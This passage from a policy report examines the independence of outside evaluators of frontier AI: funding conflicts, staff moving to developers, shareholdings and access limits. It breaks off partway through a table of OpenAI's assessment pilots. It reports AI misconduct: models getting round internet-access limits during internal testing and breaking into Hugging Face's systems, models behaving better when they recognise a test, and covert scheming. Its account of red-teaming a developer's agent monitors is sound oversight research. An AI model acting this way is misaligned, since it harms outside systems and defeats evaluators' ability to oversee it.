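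An evaluator that refuses payment still has an interest in keeping the developer as a client. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce also hopes to place evaluators inside other developers. A harsh report could put those plans at risk, and access may matter more than a fee to an organisation whose purpose is to study models. Under its terms, Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, which makes one kind of pressure easier to see.

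Commercial evaluators can have income at stake beyond their testing fees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies adopt Anthropic's models, and a damaging report could make those models harder to sell. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns about this kind of conflict, citing Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

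Evaluators have begun to set their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes AEF-1, has proposed minimum conditions that cover pay contingent on results and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Gujarat's auditors also had rules, but these had little effect until someone else chose the auditors and checked their work.

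### FrontierMath

Funding from a developer can distort an evaluation even if it doesn't make the evaluator more lenient. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems for measuring AI systems' mathematical ability. OpenAI had paid for its creation and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, up from about 2% for earlier models.

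Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. There is no public evidence that it broke this promise, but readers of the score could not consider that risk until they knew about the arrangement.

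Epoch was later less deferential to OpenAI, which had paid for the test, than the fee model would suggest. In April 2025 it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and reported a score of about 10%, much lower than OpenAI's earlier figure. The gap did not prove that the earlier figure was false, since OpenAI may have used a different version of the model, more computing power or a different selection of problems.

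Epoch now promises to disclose all research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio, so it gains a little when the industry does well, whoever pays for a particular project. (Shares held by individual evaluators create a similar conflict.)

### Dependence on donors

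Grants let evaluators refuse developers' fees but make them dependent on grant-makers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplied the funding, which was more concentrated than would be expected by chance. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one foundation may find it as hard to contradict that foundation as to contradict a paying client.

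But the pressure may run in the opposite direction. A foundation that worries about AI catastrophes might give an evaluator $6 million. If a series of reassuring results would create a 40% chance that the foundation spends its money elsewhere, those results would cost the evaluator an expected $2.4 million.

Leicht writes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for governments to require evaluations, so opponents can accuse those groups of lobbying for their sister organisations' income. He also argues that alarming findings attract press attention and can suit developers, because evidence that a model is dangerous is also evidence that it is powerful. His argument is about incentives and appearances, and he does not identify a result that a donor changed.

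His remedy is for evaluators to become businesses that are less attached to a cause and work for government institutes or civil society groups. That would separate technical work from campaigning, but the evaluators would then depend on those customers for repeat business. The customers would also need enough money to replace the foundations' funding.

Short grants limit what an evaluator can do even when the donor has no view about the result. Adan and colleagues argue that project funding can pay for a good individual evaluation but is poorly suited to monitoring models across updates or building expertise over several years. A team whose money runs out in June can't check whether the developer's August update fixed a problem the team found in March. Multi-year funding would help, especially if no single donor could end it.

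### Separating the payer from the chooser

Developers can pay for evaluations without choosing who does them. The options differ in how much control they leave with the developer.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator could lose by reporting bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract | Developer | Developer | Future fees and access |
| Unpaid evaluation | Donors, with computing from the developer | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Future access |
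| Clearinghouse | Developer, at a set price | Clearinghouse | Little, if the developer can't reject its choice |
| Mandatory pooled fund | All developers, through a levy | Fund's administrator | Little, unless the administrator wants good news |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that developers would join voluntarily. They suggest that each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million for a leading company in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and replace them after a set period. It would also give the evaluators a protected way to report interference.

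The plan would start with money gathered by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body. A company that disliked the fund's choices could stop paying, so the fund's managers would have the same reason to avoid offending developers that individual evaluators have now. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the levy, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may have large costs but little capital spending.

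Kalkar and colleagues propose compulsory contributions to fund independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a public authority licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. One public body would decide which organisations qualify. A separately governed administrator would collect the levy and assign the work, and developers and evaluators would have no role in governing that administrator. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. Where several evaluators qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not choose the replacement.

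The administrator would pay the evaluator when it reached agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence, and would not need to see the findings. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A protected reserve within the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could block. The four people who wrote the proposal all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in seeing the field funded.

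In Gujarat, accuracy seems to have improved further when pay depended on it, which suggests also paying AI evaluators for accuracy. That is difficult because AI has no equivalent of a pollution meter to settle which evaluator was right. One solution would be for a fund to give evaluators a model trained to hide a particular behaviour and reward those who found it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical scheme, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. This would test evaluators' skill better than their willingness to report unwelcome findings, because those who suspected an exercise would have no reason to fear a developer's reaction.

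A clearinghouse would need less public money. It would match developers with qualified evaluators at a fixed price, which the developer would pay. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would have assigned agencies to rate complex securities. The final law required a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, never set up the system. The rating agencies' experience suggests that developers and their established evaluators could both oppose a clearinghouse, since they would lose the freedom to choose whom they work with.

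Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can choose who reviews a financial firm while the firm pays for the review. The regulator can require a review by an outside "skilled person", appointed either by the regulator itself or by the firm. The firm pays in both cases.

### A levy and the people who set it

Supporters of a compulsory AI levy often point to the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse to oversee company auditors. Public companies, brokers and dealers must pay for it through an "accounting support fee". The 2026 fee was $306.0 million, with $280.3 million due from public companies and $25.7 million from brokers and dealers, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026).

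This precedent is of limited help because the fee pays for the body that oversees auditors, while companies still choose and pay the auditors. Congress left in place the conflict that DeAngelo described and added a supervisor to make poor audits more likely to be exposed. The PCAOB example shows that a government can collect a levy of this size from industry, but not whether an administrator can use one to assign and pay auditors.

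A levy also makes its recipient depend on whoever approves the budget. For 2026, the SEC cut the PCAOB's fee by 18.4% and its budget by 9.4%, and reduced the PCAOB chair's pay by 52% and other board members' by 42%, according to CFO Dive. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, as saying that the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies and calling budget oversight a check on the board's power over audit firms. A body that fears next year's budget decision has a reason to avoid annoying the people who make it, though these cuts may have been justified and don't refer to any particular audit. A fund for AI evaluators could reduce this risk with a levy fixed by formula for several years.

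Companies can also commit money in advance. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board needs further payments from Meta to continue, so the financial pressure returns as the trust runs low.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a more encouraging precedent. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund it, and separate committees oversee the research and review the results. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two studies linking fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry had challenged the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. The finding was useful to the agency and unwelcome to industry, which suggests that joint funding may work best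 when the funders want different answers. A fund paid for only by AI developers would lack funders with opposing interests.

### Cost, expertise and delay

The cost of assigning evaluators is modest for the companies. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, an outside evaluation costs $2 million, and a second team repeats one in five. The total is $48 million a year. A levy at Koivula and Tlaie's rate would raise between $50 million and $250 million from five leading companies, depending on how much they spent. It would be a heavier burden on smaller developers, for whom Kalkar and colleagues propose a sliding scale.

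Finding enough qualified evaluators is a harder problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the experiment could use. Italy's reform attracted almost 14,000 new auditors. In AI, only one or two organisations may be able to carry out a demanding biological test. Choosing between two evaluators is barely random assignment, and both would evaluate the same developer repeatedly.

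The Italian evidence is mixed on whether inexperience matters. In small towns, newly recruited auditors produced most of the improvement, perhaps because they had no old ties to mayors. But the reform also worked in larger towns, which could receive only experienced auditors, and Vannutelli found larger effects where auditors had more expertise. An administrator should therefore draw at random only from evaluators with the right skills, and use part of the levy to train more of them, though training would take years to enlarge the pool.

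Delay matters because developers compete to release models quickly. If the administrator waited for a finished model before inviting bids, comparing test plans and hearing objections, testing could start several weeks late. The administrator could instead assign evaluators in advance, for example by drawing one team for each developer every year. The team could then prepare its tests and pass security checks before the model was ready. Longer assignments give a developer more time to win over the evaluators, but the improvement in town finances under Italian auditors lasted throughout their three-year terms, probably mainly because the mayor couldn't reappoint them.

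Assigning evaluators also works only if the company has to cooperate. In Gujarat, about three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, even though the regulator could legally close them for it. Some of these plants disputed that the rules applied to them, and others had closed. Assigning auditors did not noticeably raise the number of submissions. An AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could decline to provide its model unless the law required access.

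## Where evaluators' staff come from and where they go next

Even evaluators that take no money from developers employ people who used to work for a developer or may want to work for one next. Critics call this movement of staff between an overseer and the companies it oversees a revolving door. It can affect an evaluator's judgement in two opposite ways.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, call these the rent-seeking and human capital hypotheses. Under the first, officials go easy on companies to please a future employer. Under the second, employers hire for expertise, so officials get better jobs by doing demanding work well. Barney Frank, a former US congressman, found the second idea implausible for credit raters. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Job Rating Game* (2019) quotes him as saying that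 criticising a company and then hoping to be hired by it contradicts "what we know about human nature".

Both hypotheses could be true of the same AI evaluator, because a developer may admire someone who finds a flaw in its model and still resent that person for publishing it. In DeAngelo's terms, hoping for a job could then raise the chance of finding a problem and lower the chance of reporting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator who doesn't want to work for a developer has a 50% chance of finding a dangerous ability and an 80% chance of reporting it once found, so the public has a 40% chance of learning of it. A colleague who wants such a job works harder and has a 60% chance of finding it. The public is more likely to learn of it from the colleague only if the colleague reports more than about 67% of what they find.

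### Analysts, patent examiners and government lawyers

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. They compared the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies and measured how the gap changed before an analyst switched jobs. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, which also became less informative about credit quality. They showed no sign of inflating other companies' ratings.

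According to *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018), the effect was modest, roughly 10% of a standard deviation in ratings. Elisabeth Kempf's research on analysts at Moody's found some support for both hypotheses. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that the analysts who moved on were more accurate overall, but ProMarket reports that their ratings of their future employers' securities got worse during their last year at Moody's.

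Tabakovic and Wollmann's study has the strongest design of the three main ones. They linked more than a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office allocates applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked. Examiners granted 63% of applications on average. Those who later left for law firms had a grant rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for the firm that hired them than for other firms.

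Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether these examiners simply preferred certain firms, which would explain both their decisions and their choice of job. The examiners were also about 5 percentage points more lenient towards firms that did not hire them but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did. They favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find work, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. The examiners' decisions also seem to have been worse, since patents granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations.

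deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Those who left had won higher damages than their colleagues in cases that included damages, but were otherwise no tougher or softer. Those who joined firms specialising in defending clients against the SEC had been clearly tougher. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of this specialisation, rather than the median, was associated with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% greater likelihood of having charged the company's chief executive.

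Able lawyers may win more and get better job offers, whatever their motives. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving, and the results held. They found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, but only for some outcomes. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms got results no different from those of other SEC lawyers, but that comparison covered only 195 lawyer-case pairs.

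### Why the results differ

One likely reason is whether a strict decision hurts the future employer.

| People studied | Future employer | What a strict decision does to that employer | Behaviour before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit analysts | A company they rated | Raises its borrowing costs | More lenient |
| Patent examiners | A law firm that files applications | Costs its client a patent | More lenient |
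| SEC trial lawyers | A law firm that defends accused companies | Usually little, and tough prosecutors make clients need good defenders | Tougher, on average |

The studies also cover different stages of the work. deHaan and colleagues could see only cases that the SEC had already filed, so they could not tell whether lawyers had dropped investigations to please someone. They found no extra leniency in cases with heavy media coverage, where dropping charges would have been difficult, but this is indirect evidence at best. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive.

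An AI evaluator who wants to join the developer whose model they are testing is in much the same position as a credit analyst, because the company they assess might later hire them. The patent study suggests that the problem could spread beyond one company. There are so few frontier developers that each is a prospective employer for most evaluators, so an evaluator might try not to seem troublesome to any of them. On the other hand, developers employ red teams to find faults, so they have more use for a demanding tester than a bond issuer has for a strict analyst.

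How closely others check the work also matters. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe supervisors' approval of patent decisions as mostly a "rubber stamp", whereas an SEC lawyer argues in open court against opponents who contest every step. An AI evaluator who drops a line of inquiry halfway through a test may face no opponent and leave no record of the reason.

### A small pool of qualified people

An opinion article in Fortune (2026), written in support of a bill to create a market for outside verification, argued that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. Evaluators therefore recruit from developers. Jade Leung, formerly AISI's chief technology officer, and Beth Barnes, METR's founder, both once worked at OpenAI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, was OpenAI's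 policy and ethics adviser. Critics of the present system have similar histories. *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that Bogen, who works at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, was a responsible-AI lead at Meta.

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the non-profit from which METR grew, and became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of OpenAI. The Foundation's purpose is charitable, so this differs from taking a senior commercial job, and nobody has shown that the prospect of a seat influenced any test. But readers of its earlier reports on OpenAI's models could not have known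 that one of the institute's leaders would later help govern the company.

Pay makes it hard to stop staff moving from evaluators to developers. In 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised its director's post at £100,000 to £162,500. Leading developers were already advertising research jobs at more than $300,000 a year in 2025, plus shares. The director of a government institute could therefore get a large pay rise by joining a company as one of its many scientists.

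AISI also needed special permission to recruit as quickly as the companies do. British law normally requires departments to fill civil service posts by fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces that rule, can allow exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AISI's candidates were used to going from application to starting work in about a week. In 2024 the Commission began piloting "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for specified kinds of role without seeking permission for each one. Candidates had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored how AISI used the approvals, and later expanded the scheme and extended it to other organisations.

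These appointments are for fixed periods. Civil Service Commission (2025) lists a head of testing whom AISI appointed for 24 months in April 2025. If evaluators behave like Kempf's analysts, whose judgement of future employers worsened in their last year, the risk covers half of a 24-month appointment. An extension or a permanent post would reduce the pressure to look elsewhere, if offered early enough. Hiring without open competition also makes it easier to recruit through personal networks, although the Commission publishes the more senior exceptions and the interviews limit favouritism.

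Experience at a developer can also be a political liability, as Collin Burns's few days at CAISI suggest. If governments treat past employment as a sign of loyalty to one company, they will exclude many of the people who best understand how the models work.

### Shares in developers

Former employees may also keep shares in the company they left. No public register lists evaluators' holdings, so outsiders cannot tell how common this is. If an adverse finding cut a developer's value by 2%, an evaluator with $500,000 of its shares would lose $10,000, which is probably too little to matter. An evaluator who had been an early employee and held $10 million would lose $200,000, close to the highest salary on offer for AISI's director. That evaluator would also have a financial reason to judge a competitor's model harshly.

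Owning shares in a developer can restrict what an evaluator says about it, even if the evaluator's findings would not affect the share price. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company and allowed it to cancel the vested shares of those who refused. OpenAI dropped these terms after press reports and said it had never cancelled anyone's shares under them. A former employee bound by such a promise could hardly have published a frank evaluation of an OpenAI model.

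The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to use evaluators that "disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest". The clause's examples concern organisations, which should not, for instance, belong to a developer or do other significant business with it. The clause does not mention shares held by individual staff, so each organisation decides for itself how to treat them.

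### Shared circles and shared views

Evaluators can come to share developers' views even if they have no job offer from a developer and own no shares in one. An article on ProMarket describes how this might happen at the SEC. The SEC's lawyers deal constantly with lawyers who defend companies and who are sceptical of shareholders' class actions, but have almost no contact with the lawyers who bring those actions. They may adopt the defence lawyers' opinions simply because they seldom hear the other side's.

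*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months as embedded evaluators. The two organisations had already done joint research on models that scheme. That work gives the team a head start in finding problems, but it may also make them reluctant to conclude that a method they helped OpenAI test does not work. They will also spend far more time with the people who build the models than with anyone a model has harmed.

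The evaluators also know one another. Bak-Coleman points to names that recur across the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations and to funding linked to effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on reducing extreme risks from AI. His example is Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman does not identify a finding that these connections changed. They could push evaluators towards alarm as easily as towards leniency, since many people in these circles took up the work because they fear advanced AI.

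Evaluators' shared views probably have the most influence on what they choose to test. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the field is exposed to both "industry and ideological capture", and suggest that verification bodies should not decide for themselves which risks call for regulation. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva caution in CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. If every evaluator worries mainly about biological weapons and loss of control, a second evaluator will miss the same problems as the first, such as discrimination in hiring. Using evaluators from different professions would help more than adding another organisation staffed from the same network.

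### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A report can list its authors' past employers, shareholdings and current job applications with little loss of privacy. But the conflict of interest remains, and readers have to guess its effect. Disclosure also cannot cover a job that nobody has offered yet, which is the situation in the studies of analysts and patent examiners.

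Recusal means keeping a person with a conflict of interest out of a particular evaluation. US law requires this of federal employees, including CAISI's. Unless an exemption applies, it is a crime for them to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of an employer with whom they are negotiating a job. METR and Apollo Research are private organisations, so they have to write equivalent rules themselves.

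Recusals quickly leave a small team short of expertise. Suppose an evaluator has four specialists in biological risk, two of whom used to work at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. If none of them tests a former employer's models, two are left to test OpenAI's and three to test Anthropic's. The excluded specialists are also the ones who know most about how that company builds its models and where its safeguards are likely to be weak.

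Selling the shares (divestment) removes the financial conflict and lets the person work on every model. This is difficult while a developer is privately held, because employees can usually sell only with the company's permission. A forced sale may also bring a large tax bill. US government officials can defer the tax when ethics rules require them to sell, but employees of a non-profit evaluator cannot. Until the company allows a sale, the evaluator can combine disclosure with recusal.

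### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for an overseer and working for a company it oversees. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends such gaps in both directions, along with compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, so a long gap for people leaving developers would have delayed his move into the field. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, includes "Conflict disclosures & cool off periods" among its protocols for evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. A developer can enforce part of such a rule alone by not hiring the people who evaluated it.

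The usefulness of a cooling-off period depends on what it prohibits. For a year after leaving, senior SEC officials may not personally appear before the agency for a client. In *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, the US watchdog group POGO points out that former SEC enforcement head Robert Khuzami could still give his new colleagues "behind-the-scenes" advice during that year. A similar rule would achieve even less in AI. A developer would mainly want a former evaluator's knowledge of how the tests work, which could help it build a model that passes them, and the evaluator could share that knowledge without ever contacting their old colleagues. Only a ban on taking the job, or on working on the relevant models, would prevent this.

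A full ban can harm an agency even before anyone leaves. Despite their findings, Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that cooling-off periods can discourage talented people from joining, and that the prospect of a private job may make examiners work harder. deHaan and colleagues add that an agency that bars staff from moving to private jobs would probably have to pay more. AI researchers have another reason to object, because their skills can become outdated after a year away from frontier models.

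Paying people during the gap would make it easier to accept. Suppose AISI has 100 technical staff, a fifth of them leave each year, and half of those go to developers. Paying each of the ten a senior researcher's salary of £145,000 for a year would cost £1.45 million, between 2% and 3% of the institute's funding. A small non-profit might struggle to afford the equivalent. The money need not be wasted, because staff could spend the year teaching or working on tests for other risks.

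When an auditor goes to work for a client, US audit law restricts the audit firm instead of the individual. If a company hires a member of its audit team into a role such as chief financial officer, the firm generally cannot audit that company for about a year. The partner who leads an audit must also hand over to someone else after five years, which limits how close the two sides can become. If the hiring rule were applied to AI, a developer could get rid of a critical evaluator by hiring its lead researcher, because the rule would disqualify the whole organisation. A public body could prevent this by letting the evaluator continue with a different lead.

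### Working for two developers at once

An evaluator who works inside two competing developers learns the secrets of both. A rule against working at both at once would reassure companies worried about leaks and might persuade them to allow deeper access. It would also stop an evaluator from softening a report on one developer to win a placement at the other.

Requiring each evaluation team to stay with a single developer for a whole year would take more staff. A team of six that spends four months at each developer, as Apollo Research's will at OpenAI, could complete three placements a year, so two teams, or 12 people, could cover five developers. Under the single-developer rule, the same coverage would take five teams, or 30 people. The evaluators would also lose the chance to compare companies' practices directly, and each team would depend more on one developer's goodwill. A narrower rule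 could bar individuals from moving straight from one developer's offices to a competitor's, while letting their organisation work with both.

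## Who decides what is tested and what access is given

Unless a law gives the evaluator a right of access, the developer decides what it may examine, by what means and for how long. An evaluator can therefore find nothing even if it has secure funding, a head whom no minister can dismiss and staff with no ties to any developer.

These decisions affect the first half of DeAngelo's formula, the chance of discovery, which has three parts of its own:

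P(found) = P(in scope) × P(visible, if in scope) × P(noticed in time, if visible)

Suppose a model has one dangerous behaviour. Evaluators will find it only if the agreed scope covers it, their access is deep enough to reveal it, and they notice it before that access ends. If each of these has an independent 50% chance, even evaluators who publish everything they find would have only a 12.5% chance of warning the public.

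Time matters most when the behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and the evaluators can run and read 500 tasks a week, their chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once is about 39% in one week (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) and about 95% in six weeks. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way when it can tell that it is being tested, which is not always true. Outside reviewers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

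### Six kinds of access

| Access | What an evaluator can detect | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model, through an interface | What the model can do for a user, and how easily an attacker gets past its safeguards | Abilities that the safeguards hide; anything that happened before release |
| Version without safeguards | Dangerous abilities that a refusal would conceal, such as help with a pathogen | Whether the safeguards would stop a real user |
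| Visible reasoning (the working that a model writes before it answers) | Signs that the model recognised a test or planned to deceive | Plans that the model does not write down |
| Training checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) | When a behaviour first appeared, and which part of training may have caused it | How the company's staff use the model |
| Internal records, such as activity logs, monitoring alerts and incident reports | What models did in real use inside the company, and whether anyone responded | Events that nobody recorded; records that the developer left out |
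| Staff interviews | Undocumented practices, and questions that the evaluator had not thought to ask | What staff don't know or are afraid to say |

Most outside evaluators have worked through an interface. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this gives evaluators little view of risks that arise inside AI companies. But OpenAI has supported outside testing of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and some evaluators have received versions of models without safeguards.

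Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final model is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a model that resists its developer's control could do serious damage in that period. Many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

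Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models got round limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A test of the finished model shortly before release would have come too late. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports it.

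Evaluators can get access to more than the finished model without working at the developer's office. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. Working on site helps most with access to records, live monitoring systems and staff. An evaluator who can search the logs can check whether the developer has shared all the relevant documents, which an outsider usually has to take on trust.

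Deep access is of limited use if the developer also chooses what is tested. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A developer's list is a good starting point because the developer probably knows better than anyone where its worst problems are likely to be, but it could also use that knowledge to leave those problems off the list.

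### Britain's access and the American request

UK AISI has no legal power to obtain a model. Developers voluntarily let it test models before release, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with governments as voluntary.

In September 2026 that access was interrupted. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

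Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross heads. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Two days before the report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

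The stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies", and said that reviewing new models first was existing policy. The security reason is plausible for a model that is good at finding software flaws, but it is less clear why it should apply to a close ally's testers and not to a private American organisation. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on the day the model came out, while *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get access to that day's releases.

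On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said AISI would keep its early access. Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reports that he was "very confident" about testing the latest models but warned that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment to Reuters, so the public evidence for the reversal comes mainly from the British side.

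A US-first rule could weaken AISI's work even if AISI eventually received every model. The voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409 already allows for a head start of up to 30 days. If a developer finished a model 40 days before its release and American agencies used the first 30, AISI would have ten days. According to AISI's account of how long tests take, that is enough for automated testing or a standard round, but not for several weeks of expert red-teaming.

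A foreign government wanted to shut AISI out. AISI's own minister did not, and neither, as far as anyone has reported, did the developers. Protecting the institute's director or budget would not have helped. A British law requiring access would strengthen AISI's position against a reluctant developer. But if the US government prohibited the access that British law required, the developer would have to disobey one of the two governments or stay out of the British market, and it might well stay out.

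### From two short visits to a public pledge

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a developer's internal systems in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues describe how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The two visits were useful, but each covered a narrow subject and involved very few people.

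Public pressure grew as details of the incident emerged. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not make the same commitment.

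The two pledges left most practical questions open. Apollo Research welcomed them in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave the evaluators' findings little weight.

OpenAI also made commitments under a White House accord and later presented its agreements with outside assessors as fulfilling them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which was much stronger than the accord.

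Anthropic made its arrangement with METR in October. In early November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that this raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

### OpenAI's four pilots

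On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

| Assessor | Subject | Scale | Main access |
|---|---|---|---|
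| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flag, some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | A group of researchers using Goodfire's own software | Model internals |
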